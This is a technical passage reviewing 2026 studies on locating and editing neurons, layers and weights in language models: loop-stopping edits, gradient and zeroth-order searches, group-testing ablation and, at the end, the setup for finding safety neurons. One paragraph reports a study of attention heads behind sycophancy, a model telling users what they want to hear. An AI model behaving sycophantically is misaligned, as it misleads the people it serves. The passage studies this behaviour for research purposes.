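Applying α = 1 to every neuron in the two layers raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9 to 33 percent, while removing a random direction gave only 12.5 percent. The agent's final edit applied α = 6 to just 64 neurons per layer, those that wrote most strongly along u in looping text. With this edit, the model scored 55 percent on practice problems and 48.1 percent on MATH-500.

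The random direction is a control for u, but not for the choice of neurons or layers. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes the edit as a form of activation steering that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, with a strength that depends on the current activations. On this reading, the 128 neurons detect loops, and their rewritten output vectors push the model away from them. As with the reversed neuron in Gemma 4 E2B, the edit's success shows that these neurons can be used to stop loops, but not that they cause them.

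The search took 15.6 hours, 158 turns and 89.7 million tokens. According to Barry, finding the loop direction took 15 minutes, while choosing the neurons and the strength of the edit took about 8 hours.

### Scoring layers by what they write during a loop

Salloum and Ali (2026), in *Tree-Ising*, replaced the agent with a fixed recipe. They ran the unedited model on 384 practice problems and sorted the tokens in its answers. Loop tokens come from inside a repeated passage, and protected tokens come from before a loop starts or from correct, finished answers. For each layer, they took the difference between the average residual vectors on loop and protected tokens. From this they subtracted half of a "concluding direction", which points from the earlier part of a successful chain of thought towards its end. The score of layer ℓ is

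s = u · (m̄_loop − m̄_protected)

where u is the combined direction for that layer, scaled to length 1, and the two m̄ terms are the average outputs of its MLP block on each group of tokens. If a block writes 0.5 along u on loop tokens and 0.1 on protected tokens, it scores 0.4. This is the familiar difference in means, applied to a whole block instead of a neuron, so it measures association with looping and not the effect of an edit.

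Layers 15, 19 and 23 each scored at least twice as high as any other layer. Salloum and Ali excluded layer 23, the last one, and chose the two highest-scoring layers that remained, which were the agent's pair, 15 and 19. They adopted the exclusion only after seeing these scores. They then applied the same rule to a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B, and got layers 15 and 19 again. This is weak confirmation, as Salloum and Ali acknowledge, because the two models share a layout in which every fourth layer, including 15, 19 and 23, uses full attention and the rest use a kind that needs less computation.

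Salloum and Ali used gradient attribution to estimate how removing each MLP block's output would change the log-probability of continuing the loop. Layers 14, 21, 18 and 16 ranked highest, which they describe as a failure to recover the agent's choice. But agreement with the agent is a poor standard. A better test, which they did not run, would be to edit those layers and count the loops.

Scanning the larger model to choose layers by this score took 3.6 minutes on one graphics processor, which cost about 11 cents at the price Salloum and Ali used.

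### Choosing weights inside the two layers

Within each layer, the recipe keeps the 512 neurons (of 3,584) that write most strongly along u on loop tokens. It can change a weight in their output vectors only by reversing its sign, multiplying or dividing it by 2 or 4, or combining a sign reversal with some of these factors. It looks for the changes that minimise

γ × dose + collateral + λ × (number of changed weights)

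The dose is the change in the block's output along u on loop tokens, and it should be strongly negative. Collateral is the average squared change in the output on protected tokens. The constant γ sets the strength of the edit, and λ sets the penalty for each changed weight. Unlike a ranking of single weights, this objective accounts for some interactions, because the penalty for two changes that disturb the same protected tokens in the same way is larger than the sum of their separate penalties.

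Each coordinate of the output depends only on its own row of the weight matrix, so the task splits into 1,024 independent problems per layer. A randomised method called simulated annealing solves those for both layers in 8.8 minutes. Salloum and Ali then tested their edit and the agent's under the same conditions:

| | Agent's edit | Tree-Ising |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 accuracy | 51.7% | 54.6% |
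| Answers that hit the token limit | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Weights changed | 130,188 | 112,630 |
| Requests to run the model | 50 | 4 |
| Time | 15.6 hours | 31 minutes |
| Cost | $312 | $0.90 |

Salloum and Ali quote the original 7.9 percent for the unedited model rather than rerunning it, but Barry measured a similar 7.0 percent. Their 2.9-point advantage over the agent's edit is statistically significant and just as large on the 400 problems they had not used during development. It doesn't show that their method picked better weights, because they set the dose at 1.6 times the agent's and did not test the two edits at equal strength. Their objective also includes the concluding direction. Without it, accuracy on 128 practice problems fell from 57.0 to 43.8 percent, and more than half of the answers hit the limit.

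Salloum and Ali also solved the problem without limiting the number of changes. This dense solution scored 57.8 percent on the same 128 problems, too small a sample to distinguish it from the sparse edit's 57.0 percent. It changed 7.02 million weights, 62 times as many as the sparse edit, but the number of changed weights is a poor measure of an edit's complexity. The dense solution adds a multiple of one vector to every neuron's output vector, so 4,608 numbers per layer describe it completely, whereas the sparse edit needs a list of about 56,000 positions and changes per layer.

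Barry found a much smaller set of neurons in the same two layers. The agent's edit adds some amount vⱼ of u to each neuron's output vector, so Barry only had to choose those amounts. Barry did this by linear programming, minimising Σ|vⱼ| subject to linear constraints. The constraints require a push away from u on looping tokens and almost no push on productive ones, with penalties where the solution can't satisfy them all. Minimising Σ|vⱼ| sets most amounts to zero, as the L1 penalty does in a sparse probe.

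With the list cut to eight neurons per layer, Barry's edit used 16 of the model's 86,016 MLP neurons and scored 51.7 percent on MATH-500, against 50.9 percent for the agent's edit in the same test. Each run of the solver took about a minute. The score was 47.8 percent when the loop direction was computed from the model's own answers instead of the agent's texts. So the rest of the search is easy once someone has supplied the layers and a good direction.

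### Why $312 and $0.90 are not comparable

The prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem, but the $312 paid for the agent to confirm it, construct a direction, find suitable layers and try out edits. Salloum and Ali designed their recipe after reading the agent's public logs, and the $0.90 covers one run of the finished version. On this model, the recipe reused the agent's two layers and used the agent's edit to set its dose. Salloum and Ali state all this. They leave development costs out of both figures, and they also leave out $270 for the agent's runs with smaller budgets, which had not produced a working repair.

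Their experiment on Qwen3.5-2B is fairer, because they chose the layers and the dose using only that model. The run took 26 minutes and raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 21.6 to 69.4 percent. However, the recipe still came from the work on the smaller model.

By a rough estimate, searching two layers instead of all 24 accounts for less than $3 of the $311 price difference. If annealing time grows in proportion to the number of layers, solving the problem for all 24 would take 106 minutes instead of 8.8, and the whole run would take about two hours and cost about $3.70.

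The cost of an agent's search also varies. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and spent $83.38 on model calls for ten experiments, one of which was the repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B. With 10, 25 and 50 requests, Claude's edits scored 51.4, 55.2 and 58.1 percent on MATH-500. Claude rescaled the final normalisation step, which makes sampling more random, and adjusted the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's thinking. It did not edit layers 15 and 19. The rescaling alone reached only 21 to 22 percent.

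In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) did not allow edits to the final normalisation or the output matrix. They had GPT-6 Astra search the same model three times, and each time it edited the MLP output matrix of layer 23, the layer that Salloum and Ali excluded. The gains were 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. The largest gain came from changing 1,023 weights, and the smallest from changing more than a million. Layers 15 and 19 are evidently not the only places where an edit can stop the loops.

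### A gradient search through all 24 layers

None of these studies tried ordinary training on a few weights chosen from the whole model. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, ran that comparison. With thinking switched off, Qwen3.5-0.8B can answer many problems without looping. Syed collected 7,111 of its own correct answers to training problems and rewrote them as finished chains of thought. He then ran 64 batches of this text forwards and backwards through the frozen network, added up the absolute gradient for every weight in the attention and MLP matrices, and trained only the weights with the largest totals. As a control, he trained the same number of weights at random positions. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy with a limit of 4,096 tokens, where the unedited model scored 15.4 percent:

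| Weights trained | Chosen by gradient | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39.0% | not tested |
| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

Training took between 2 and 9 minutes on one graphics processor. Generating all the example answers took another 58 minutes, but 50 examples worked nearly as well as 7,111. So searching all 24 layers by gradient took roughly as long as the Tree-Ising run on two layers, and no one had to choose layers beforehand.

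At 139,750 weights, about the size of the agent's edit, choosing the weights by gradient worked hardly better than choosing them at random, but at 1,398 weights the choice clearly mattered. Stopping the loops by changing 130,000 weights is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the fault lies in those weights. The agent set its weights by formula instead of training them, so these results don't show that its edit would work at random positions.

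Most of the weights found with the gradient were also in a different part of the network. Of the 1,398 weights, 888 lie in four columns of the attention output matrices in layers 0 to 2. Each column carries the output of a channel that is nearly constant across tokens. Qwen3.5-0.8B has no bias terms, the constants that many networks add to each layer's output, but changing the weights in one of these columns has almost the same effect as adding a bias. Training only these four columns gave about 45 percent, compared with about 20 percent for four random columns from the same matrices.

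Whether the two-layer edit or the whole-model edit is better depends on the token limit for the model's reasoning. Under the agent's original settings, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, Syed measured 52.1 percent for the agent's edit and 45.7 percent for his own 1,398-weight edit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the agent's edit scored 6.7 percent and Syed's scored 39.5 percent. The model used about 22,000 tokens per answer with the agent's edit and about 7,000 with Syed's. Users pay for these tokens on every question, and the $312 and $0.90 figures don't include that cost.

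Adding a larger gradient edit at half strength to the agent's edit raised the score to 62.2 percent, so neither search had found everything useful to change. Syed chose half strength after testing three strengths on MATH-500 itself, so the figure is probably a little high, but quarter strength gave 59.8 percent. The unedited model scores 41.0 percent with thinking switched off.

### Searching without gradients

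Narrowing could plausibly matter more when the search has no gradient to guide it. Zeroth-order optimisation trains a network using only forward passes. It nudges all the weights θ by a small random vector εz, runs the network, nudges them the opposite way and runs it again. From the two losses it estimates a gradient and takes a step:

ĝ = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / (2ε) × z

new θ = θ − ηĝ

where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss has a slope of 3 in the first and 0 in the second. With z = (1, 1) the estimate is (3, 3), and with z = (1, −1) it is (3, −3). Each estimate is wrong about the second weight, but their average, (3, 0), is right.

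The two losses provide only one number per step, however many weights there are. With d weights and a z made of random signs, the squared length of the estimate is on average d times that of the true gradient. Training fewer weights reduces this noise, but it helps only if the weights being trained can still lower the loss.

An evolution strategy tries many small random changes to the weights, scores each altered network, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored best. The score can be anything, such as the number of correct answers, because the method doesn't need its gradient.

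### One layer chosen by its outliers

*Dominant-Layer ZO* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained each of LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers separately with MeZO, a standard zeroth-order method for language models. On WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, the untrained model scored 36.54 percent, and training all layers raised this to 63.46. Training only layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0) gave 64.42 percent, one more correct answer than training all layers. Layer 0 gave 37.5, and most of the others stayed below 50. Layer 1 was also the best single layer on the other two tasks in this experiment.

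Finding the best layer by trying every one takes far more computation than it saves. At the reported step times, 10,000 steps on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, take about 2.4 hours for the full model and 32 minutes for one layer, so trying all 32 layers would take 17 hours. On DROP, which has long reading passages, trying them all would take almost 22 days, compared with 18 hours for the full model.

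Yu and colleagues avoid this with a rule that needs only a forward pass. They choose the earliest layer in which the largest activation is more than 1,000 times the average size. A single example was enough to identify layer 1 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 6 in Qwen3-8B, and larger samples gave the same answer. In both models, the chosen layer had the best score, sometimes tied, on every task in the full sweeps. The table gives average scores over nine tasks:

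| Training | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.29 | 75.62 |
| One layer, zeroth-order | 72.44 | 85.67 |
| All layers, zeroth-order | 71.87 | 84.52 |
| All layers, with gradients | 81.37 | 88.36 |

Restricting the search to one layer did not reduce quality on average, although the differences of 0.57 and 1.15 points are too small to show that it is better. Searching without gradients did reduce quality, especially in LLaMA2-7B.

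The rule finds a layer that is easy to train by trial and error, which may not be where a task is learned or stored. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that a random nudge to an early layer with very large activations passes through all the later layers and changes the loss enough to give a clear signal. When they trained single layers with gradients instead, most of them worked. Layer 0 of LLaMA2-7B reached 64.42 percent on WSC that way, compared with 37.5 percent without gradients.

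They also narrowed the search within layer 1. Training only the 1 percent of its MLP neurons with the most extreme activations gave 62.5 percent on WSC, while training the rest of the MLP block gave 37.5 percent. This shows that the extreme neurons matter on WSC, but the rest of the block is not a matched random control. On COPA, training the same small set gave 83 percent, compared with 87 percent for the whole layer and 81 percent without training. Ji and colleagues had similarly fine-tuned only keystone neurons, but they used gradients and trained neurons in many layers.

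### The Countdown test

Yu and colleagues tested whether the choice of layer also works for evolution strategies by training Qwen3-8B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Every run used a population of 16 for 200 rounds, and the test set had 2,000 puzzles.

| Layers trained | Accuracy | Share of the full-model gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.15% | 0% |
| All | 58.70% | 100% |
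| Layer 6 | 52.35% | 79% |
| Layer 0 | 35.25% | 21% |
| Layer 34 | 32.00% | 10% |

Layer 6, chosen by the outlier rule, did far better than the other two single layers. Layer 34 also has extreme activations, so its poor result supports the claim that an early position matters too. But narrowing the search hurt performance this time, as layer 6 fell 6.35 points short of the full model. The experiment covers only one model and task, and 33 of the 36 layers remain untested. All runs used the same step size, which may suit either the full model or a single layer better.

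### Time and memory saved

The table gives the time per zeroth-order training step in LLaMA2-7B, for three tasks with increasingly long inputs:

| Task | All layers | Layer 1 only | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 0.87 s | 0.19 s | 4.52-fold |
| WSC | 1.77 s | 1.10 s | 1.61-fold |
| DROP | 6.53 s | 5.85 s | 1.12-fold |

Nudging and updating the weights became about 30 times faster, as expected when training only 3 percent of them. But every step still needs two forward passes through the whole network. On DROP, these already took 89 percent of the time, so the faster updates saved little overall. Training only the extreme neurons saves little more. On COPA, it cut the step from 0.19 to 0.17 seconds.

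Narrowing the search saved little memory. Peak use fell only from 12.92 to 12.83 GiB in LLaMA2-7B and from 16.48 to 16.01 GiB in Qwen3-8B, because the whole model must stay in memory for the forward passes. The large saving comes from not using gradients, since training all of LLaMA2-7B with AdamW, a standard gradient method, took 50.88 GiB.

Selecting weights by gradient needs less memory than training them, but still a lot. Syed's method keeps a running total for every candidate weight. For all 6.7 billion weights of LLaMA2-7B, the totals alone would take 12.6 GiB in 16-bit numbers, as much as the model itself. For one layer, they would take 0.4 GiB. Scoring neurons instead of weights also takes much less memory, because it requires only one total per neuron, and the model has only about 350,000 MLP neurons. In either case, the backward pass needs activations saved from the forward pass.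 Choosing an early layer hardly reduces these, because the gradient must pass back through every later layer.

Narrowing to one layer could therefore save far more memory in training with gradients than in zeroth-order training. AdamW stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight it trains. In 16-bit numbers, the model plus these three quantities for layer 1 alone would take about 13.7 GiB before activations, not much more than zeroth-order training uses. In the single-layer runs on LLaMA2-7B, training layer 1 with gradients scored 68.27 percent on WSC, 84 on COPA and 43.87 on DROP. Zeroth-order training of the same layer scored 64.42, 87 and 41.05.

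## Whether narrowing by layer misses important units

A search limited to one or two layers misses any important units in the others. The Gemma 4 study provides little evidence on how much this matters, but other studies provide more. One selected units from all layers together, then repeated the selection within a single layer. Others widened the range of layers, compared a filter that needs little compute with exact ablations, or tested units in large groups.

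### Selecting units from all layers together

If a user gives a language model only the word "Ecuador", the prompt doesn't show that they want the name of the country's capital. Adding ten worked examples makes the task clear. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for a few units that could replace those examples.

Their units are not MLP neurons. At each token position, an attention head produces a list of 128 or 256 numbers, which a matrix then converts into an addition to the residual stream. Each of these numbers counts as one unit. Llama 3.2 3B has 86,016 of them, Qwen3-8B has 147,456 and Gemma 3 4B has 69,632. The search works as follows:

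1. Run 100 prompts with ten examples each and 100 prompts without examples. For each unit i, subtract its average activation on the second set from its average on the first. Call the difference a′ᵢ.
2. Estimate how much adding a′ᵢ to the unit would raise the logit of the correct answer when the prompt has no examples. The estimate is gᵢ × a′ᵢ, where gᵢ is a stabilised gradient.
3. Select the n units with the largest estimates.
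4. Give each unit a strength sᵢ, so that the intervention adds sᵢ × a′ᵢ. The strength starts at 1 for the selected units and 0 for the rest. Recompute the gradient with the intervention in place, adjust the strengths to make the correct answer more probable, keep at most n of them above or below zero, and repeat.

The fourth step can replace a unit from the first selection with any other unit in the network. It runs for up to 50 rounds from each of ten starting points. As in other gradient searches, restricting this step to one layer would save little computation.

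The stabilised gradient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing an output back to its inputs. It changes only the backward pass, where it treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a fixed number, the function's output divided by its input. A unit whose input to a function falls on the flat part of that function therefore still gets credit, whereas an ordinary gradient would give it none. When the network multiplies two activations together, the method halves the gradient to avoid counting their product twice.

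### Why the top-ranked units are not the best set

Ernst and colleagues illustrated the need for the fourth step with English-to-French translation in Llama 3.2 3B. They took the 16 units with the highest first estimates and altered a sample of them, singly and in pairs. Some units lowered the logit of the correct French word, although the estimate had predicted a rise. A unit's effect also did not grow in proportion to its strength. In pairs from different layers, the effect of one unit depended on the strength of the other, and the logit was highest when the two strengths differed.

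Their appendix shows how such a dependence arises. Let a₁ = x, let two later units a₂ and a₃ each copy a₁, and let the output be a₂ × a₃. With x = 2, the output is 4. Adding 1 to a₁ raises the output to 9, a gain of 5. Adding 1 to a₂ alone raises it to 6, a gain of 2. Making both changes gives 4 × 3 = 12, a gain of 8, which is 1 more than the sum of the separate gains. The gradient estimate of the gain from adding 1 to a₁ is 4 at the start and 5 after the change to a₂, which is closer to the remaining gain of 6.

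Re-estimation can't reveal every interaction. For example, in the a × b network with both units at zero, both gradients stay at zero however often the search recomputes them. Ernst and colleagues reduce this risk by starting nine of the ten runs from random strengths.

Removing attention heads together reveals larger interactions. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied the heads that GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name in a sentence about two people. Three heads normally write the name. Removing them changes the logit gap between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

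Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant unit, so no score that uses only these measurements from the intact network can distinguish the two. A staged search that ablates one layer at a time will therefore drop a layer that contains only dormant backups, because that layer will look unimportant.

To find backups, they first remove a known set S and then score every other unit:

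score of unit u = effect of ablating u after S is gone − effect of ablating u with S present

Scoring each candidate takes two forward passes, plus two shared by all candidates. The score separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads instead, matched for damage and depth, lowered the AUROC to about 0.40. A gradient-based version reached 0.938, so searching every layer for backups need not take many passes.

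Removing units together can also do less damage than expected. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examines heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ablating the top six heads together had only 17 to 24 percent of the effect predicted by adding their separate effects. For the top ten, the figure was 96 percent for one kind of sycophancy and 127 to 148 percent for two others. The paper attributes the six-head result to the heads compensating for one another, but that would make the joint effect larger than the sum, as it was in GPT-2. We would expect a smaller effect if the heads work in sequence, so that removing one already does most of the damage.

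Some evidence suggests that interactions matter less for MLP neurons. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measures 184 pairs among the top 30 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs among the top 20 in Qwen3-4B. The interactions were noisy and did not add up to a consistent correction, so the paper keeps the sum of single-neuron effects as a first approximation. But all these neurons ranked highly on their own, so the test could not have found a dormant backup neuron.

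### Results with 1 to 64 units

Ernst and colleagues tested their method on 12 tasks. In six of them, the answer is already in the prompt, as when the model must pick the fruit from a list of three words. In the other six, the model must produce something new, such as a capital city or a past tense. The table gives average accuracy on prompts without examples:

| Model and type of task | Unaltered | Function vector, best layer | 64 units, first selection | 64 units, refined |
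|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, answer in prompt | 28% | 63% | 73% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, new answer | 2% | 57% | 66% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, answer in prompt | 3% | 43% | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B, new answer | 4% | 33% | 53% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B, answer in prompt | 12% | not tested | 74% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 4B, new answer | 1% | not tested | 72% | 86% |

An older intervention, the function vector, adds the combined average output of several important attention heads to the residual stream. It changes thousands of numbers, but 64 well-chosen units worked much better. Many tasks needed only 4 to 32 units, and the results often matched those from putting ten examples in the prompt. Raising the limit from 64 units to several thousand added at most 3 points.

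Refinement raised accuracy by 14 to 34 points, partly by tuning each unit's strength separately, whereas the first selection used one strength for all its units. Refinement also changed the selection, and many of the refined units were not in the first one. To measure how much the change in units mattered, one would have to keep the first selection and tune only its strengths, or tune the strengths of 64 random units. Ernst and colleagues report neither test. The random control is needed because, in Syed's work on reasoning loops, training weights at random positions worked almost as well as training selected ones once enough weights were trained.

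The stabilised gradient contributed less than the paper suggests. Without refinement, selecting 64 units with it gave lower accuracy than selecting them with the ordinary gradient in three of the six rows above.

The experiment shows that these units can make the model perform a task, but it doesn't test whether the model depends on them when it reads ten examples.

### One layer against all layers

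Ernst and colleagues then restricted the same search to a single layer, a third of the way through the model. With fewer than 64 units, selecting from all layers was substantially more accurate. With 64 or more, one layer was enough for an effective intervention.

This is probably because each unit can push the residual stream only along its own fixed direction. A layer has 2,048 to 4,096 of these units, and 64 of them together can push the stream in many different directions. With only four units, the search has to find ones that already point in useful directions, and the whole network has about 30 times as many candidates as a single layer. Narrowing therefore loses the most when the goal is a very short list, as it usually is.

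However, Ernst and colleagues used the same default layer for every task and model in this comparison, at one third of the network's depth, following earlier work on function vectors. For function vectors, using the best layer for each task instead raised accuracy on new-answer tasks from 36 to 57 percent in Llama and from 16 to 33 percent in Qwen. A better layer might also have narrowed the gap for small sets of units.

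Their experiments with open-ended writing suggest that some layers are safe to leave out of the search. They searched Gemma-2-9B for sets of 256 units that make its answers express a given concept, and examined 150 concepts for which this worked well. Almost none of the selected units were in the first third of the model. Eighty-one units appeared in more than 80 percent of the sets, so they made up at least a quarter of the average set. These units probably help to express concepts in general, so a set can work well for one concept even though many of its units are not specific to that concept.

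### Widening the range of layers

Another way to test a layer filter is to loosen it and see whether the search then picks units in other layers. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this for attention heads. The researchers showed a model ten labelled words and, in some runs, added a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at one of them. The model had to name the affected position or answer "none". The text was the same in every run, so the model could not find the answer there.

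Zou and colleagues looked for "gate heads", which influence whether the model reports any position. They chose the candidate layers by comparing the residual stream in runs where the model named a position with runs where it answered "none". The range began where the two groups started to separate. It ended just before the layer where the ten injected positions became easy to tell apart. In Gemma 3 12B, this gave layers 21 to 28 of the 48 layers.

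They selected 32 heads jointly within that range. Each head had a trainable score, and the model ran with only the 32 highest-scoring heads patched. Training adjusted the scores to make position reports either more or less likely, while the model's weights stayed fixed. The training signal comes from the effect of the whole set, so this method allows for interactions between heads.

They then repeated the search in Gemma over layers 12 to 27. Layers 12 to 20 contained 56 percent of the candidate heads, so a random selection of 32 would have included about 18 from those layers. Only 5 of the 32 heads selected for turning reports on were there, and only 2 of the 32 selected for turning them off. The rest were in layers 21 to 27.

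This is good evidence that the original range was not arbitrary, but the test covers only one model and adds only earlier layers, leaving two thirds of the network unsearched. Zou and colleagues also don't report whether the few heads in earlier layers made the intervention more effective. The selection was not very sparse either, since 32 heads are a quarter of the 128 in the original range. In all three models they studied, the selected heads clearly outperformed random heads from the same layers only somewhere between 16 and 32 heads.

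To find the heads that determine which position the model names, Zou and colleagues patched heads one at a time across the layers, without narrowing the search first. One or two heads had by far the largest effects. In each model, these were in the layer where the injected positions first became easy to tell apart, so searching only that layer would have found the same heads. Testing heads one at a time could still have missed backup heads in other layers.

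### Finding critical units by splitting groups

Testing every layer exactly becomes practical if each test covers many units. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) traces this idea to Robert Dorfman, who proposed in 1943 to screen army recruits for syphilis by mixing their blood samples. If a mixed sample tests negative, nobody in the group is infected, so further tests are needed only for groups that test positive, to find out which member or members are infected.

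The same method can find critical units. Ablate a whole group, and if the behaviour survives, discard every unit in it. If the behaviour fails, split the group in half and test again. With one critical unit among 16, a positive test of all 16 leaves four more halvings, and one last test confirms that the other units are harmless. That makes 6 tests instead of 16. For k critical units among N, *Adaptive Group Testing on Networks with Community Structure* (2021) gives a guarantee of at most

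k × ⌈log₂ N⌉ + k + 1 tests

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. More refined schemes need roughly k log₂(N/k). To find 50 critical neurons among the 430,080 in Gemma 4 E4B, the guarantee is 1,001 tests, or about 50 seconds per input at twenty passes a second, instead of 6 hours for single ablations.

The guarantee assumes that a group tests positive if and only if it contains a critical unit. Neural networks can violate this assumption. In the max(a, b) network, the pair tests positive but each unit alone tests negative, so the search ends without finding either one. In the a − b network with a = b, the pair tests negative, so the search discards two units that are each critical alone. *A framework for generalized group testing with inhibitors* (2018) extends the theory to items that mask others in this way, and proposes using it to classify neurons.

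Removing a random tenth of Inception-v3's filters breaks the network, so a positive test on a group that size doesn't mean any one filter in it is critical. The search then has to make many splits before it can discard anything. The method also needs k to be small. With 40,000 important neurons in E4B, the bound would exceed 800,000 tests, nearly twice as many as testing each neuron separately.

### Group ablation after an attribution filter

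*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) applied group splitting to language models. Its units are coordinates of an MLP block's output. Qin and colleagues found that units of this kind could break a model. One of the tasks was arithmetic with numbers up to 299.

A gradient method first scores the model's components and keeps those with the highest scores. Contrastive hierarchical ablation then searches each layer separately. It replaces a group of coordinates with their average values and measures how often the model's answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, separately for prompts that fit a simple rule, such as "the first number is divisible by 3", and for prompts that don't. If the higher of the two rates is confidently below 20 percent, the search drops the group. Otherwise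 it splits the group and continues.

One search in Qwen2-7B nearly matched the theory's assumptions. Ablating 475 coordinates in layer 4 reduced accuracy from 100 percent to at most 1 percent. Ablating one half of the group had the same effect, while ablating the other half left accuracy above 80 percent. Further splits led to a single coordinate, and ablating it alone reduced accuracy to 3 percent or less.

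To check the search, Sovrano and colleagues also ablated every retained coordinate singly. The table compares the two for arithmetic:

| Model and direction of change | Critical units found | Strongest units found | Share of exhaustive ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, right to wrong | 120 of 160 | 48 of 48 | 1.96% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, right to wrong | 38 of 38 | 17 of 17 | 2.63% |
| GPT-J, right to wrong | 298 of 398 | 24 of 24 | 4.06% |
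| Qwen2-7B, wrong to right | 11 of 168 | 1 of 3 | 1.46% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, wrong to right | 3 of 23 | 0 of 1 | 0.42% |
| GPT-J, wrong to right | 10 of 16 | 7 of 8 | 0.41% |

The strongest units are those that change at least half of the answers. Group splitting found all of them when the change was from right to wrong. It did badly when the change was from wrong to right, because removing one coordinate may correct a wrong answer, but removing it together with hundreds of others usually damages the model. The group then shows no improvement, and the search drops it.

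These recall figures cover only the units that passed the filter, so they don't show whether it removed important ones. In Qwen2-1.5B, the default setting kept all 43,008 coordinates that the second stage could have tested (28 layers of 1,536 each). Sovrano and colleagues also tried stricter settings, and counted the critical units for which they could also find a readable rule predicting when the unit matters. They found 34 such units with a limit of 80,000 on the filter's list and 37 with a limit of 43,000, but only 24 with a limit of 25,000.

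A stricter filter could have lost nearly all the strongest units in Qwen2-7B. Of the 50 coordinates with the highest gradient scores for arithmetic, 37 were in layer 27, the last one, and none were in layers 3 or 4. Of the 50 with the largest effects under exact ablation, 42 were in layers 3 and 4, and only 4 were in layers 26 and 27. Choosing a layer by the top gradient scores would therefore have led to layer 27 and missed most of the strongest units. This is the clearest evidence here that narrowing can miss important units, and the problem was the score used to narrow the search. Exact ablation of whole layers might have identified layers 3 and 4, but Sovrano and colleagues did not test this.

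It is less clear that the early units do arithmetic. Some may only keep later activations in a normal range, as the critical units found by Qin and colleagues seem to do. Only 9 of the 135 units found for arithmetic in Qwen2-7B were also among the 120 found for a second, unrelated task, which suggests that most of them don't have such a general role. But two random selections of these sizes would usually share none, so the overlap is probably not chance, and the paper doesn't report whether the 9 include the strongest units.

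### From cell classes to single neurons

*ApproxBrain* compares group splitting with a staged search, using simulations based on the wiring of fly nervous systems. The staged search narrows from classes of cells to single neurons, and a neuron can stay in the circuit only if every group containing it stays. The paper warns that coarse screening can therefore permanently exclude a circuit whose neurons are spread thinly over many classes. It also describes a control that randomly shuffles the class labels to test whether the biological classes help or any grouping would work as well, but it reports no results for it.

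In a simulation of walking with 4,604 neurons, an earlier study had found a sufficient circuit of 148 neurons, consisting of one stimulated neuron, 144 motor neurons and three others. The searches had to keep the stimulated and motor neurons and find the other three among the remaining 4,459. Group splitting reached a circuit of 148 neurons in five of seven runs, after 66 to 97 tests, more than the 43 that the guarantee would allow for three critical units. Three of these five runs found exactly the published circuit. The other two of the seven runs stopped at 319 and 4,046 neurons.

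The staged search did not miss the three neurons, but after 400 tests it still kept 73 neurons that the circuit did not need. It did better in a simulation of the fly's whole central nervous system (176,422 neurons), where group splitting made little progress. However, the staged search was allowed 1,200 tests and group splitting only 250, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better at that scale.

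On artificial problems with ten neurons, removing one neuron at a time found the smallest circuit in all 21 runs, while the staged search missed it in 11. At that size, testing every neuron takes only ten tests per round, so there is nothing to gain from narrowing first.

The paper also shows how often testing groups of units separately gives misleading results when units interact. In 40 runs on artificial networks, the splitting method checked whether groups that it could remove separately could also be removed together. In 14 of 75 checks, they could not. This never happened in networks where the neurons' effects added up, but it happened in 73 percent of checks where either of two neurons could do the same job. A splitting search in a language model would need the same check, because transformers also have backup units.

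## Safety behaviour: neurons that separate an aligned model from its base

Most of the searches so far compared what one model does on different inputs. Safety training also lets researchers compare two versions of the same model, one trained to decline harmful requests and one not. They can give both versions the same text and look for neurons whose activations differ. They can then copy those neurons' activations from the safer version into the other and measure how much safer its answers become.

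In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used three versions each of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to look for safety neurons. The base model was trained only to predict text, and the chat-tuned model was also trained on about 110,000 conversations. The safety-tuned model was the chat-tuned model trained further on about 42,500 pairs of responses to prefer the less harmful one in each pair.

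### What the training method decided in advance

Comparing neurons between versions makes sense only if each neuron still does the same job in both. Ordinary training changes the weights that define a neuron, so Chen and colleagues used a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns only factors that multiply activations. With their settings, the method learned one factor per MLP neuron. Llama 2 7B has 352,256 of these neurons, so the number of factors was about 0.005 percent of the model's weight count.

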